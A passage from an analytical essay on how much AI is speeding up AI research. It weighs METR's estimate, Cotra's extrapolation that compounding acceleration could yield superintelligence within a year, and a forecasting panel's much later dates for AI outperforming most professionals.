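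Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering. The human researchers then assessed the agents' two studies and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach, but the result is consistent with the weakness in research taste that other tests have shown.

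The two studies are compatible with METR's estimate. Fable 5 made people much faster at improving a script in METR's pilot but achieved almost nothing in Epoch AI's test. If most progress comes from ordinary engineering and many small experiments, an assistant that rarely has a good new idea can still greatly speed up a laboratory whose staff supply the ideas. But the laboratory can then speed up only as far as its staff can keep supplying them.

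This could change soon. Models have improved since both studies, and one training method is not representative of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

### One year or more than twenty

Cotra draws the most dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

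The first step is to estimate how much AI must already be helping. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth in capability. For total growth to double while compute's contribution stays the same, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

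Cotra assumes that labour (L) and research compute (R) matter about equally for finding better algorithms, so the speed of discovery is proportional to √(L × R). If only labour increases, it must rise 4 to 9 times to make discovery 2 to 3 times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that AI may now make research labour about ten times as productive, and notes that this is close to the 12 times that some of Anthropic's staff reported.

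A tenfold gain would matter for the self-improvement loop because it is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would have required by the time of Claude Opus 4.8. But Tadepalli's objection applies here too. If research compute grew in step with labour, the required gain doesn't need to be squared, and labour only has to rise 2 to 3 times. The staff polls don't settle which figure is right, because METR had good reasons to give the polls little weight.

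The date depends even more on what happens next. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence requires ten more years of progress at the old pace. After the doubling, the first of those years takes six months:

| Time needed for each further "old" year of progress | Time for all ten |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 12 months |
| 10 per cent less than the one before | 39 months |
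| Always six months | 5 years |
| 10 per cent more than the one before | 8 years |

All four rows start from the same doubled pace, so we can't tell from METR's estimate which row applies. The estimate compares two average rates over a short period, and most of the evidence on whether the pace is still rising is redacted. The first row also requires the tenth year's worth of progress to take about nine hours, which is impossible if a company has to train and test a large model in that time. Cotra's date is therefore best read as assuming that nothing slows the loop down.

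Other forecasters expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate predictions.

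This milestone is lower than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since a system could outperform nine in ten professionals without greatly exceeding the best. The panel therefore expected an easier milestone to take more than 20 years, while Cotra's extrapolation reaches a harder one in one year. The panel's estimate also assumes that the milestone is reached this century, so including scenarios in which AI takes longer would widen the gap.

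Timing may explain some of the difference. The panel answered in April and May, when Anthropic still described its acceleration as well short of a doubling, and METR's assessment appeared half a year later. Panel members who accept METR's conclusions would presumably give earlier dates now.

But new data on Anthropic's pace would not remove the whole difference. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if each gain in capability keeps speeding up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the limits of compute, and if gains on well-specified tasks carry over to work that is hard to score. The panel's milestone covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly. If AI needs years of practice with real clients, patients or pupils to find out what works in that occupation, AI research could become ten times as fast without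 bringing the date much closer.
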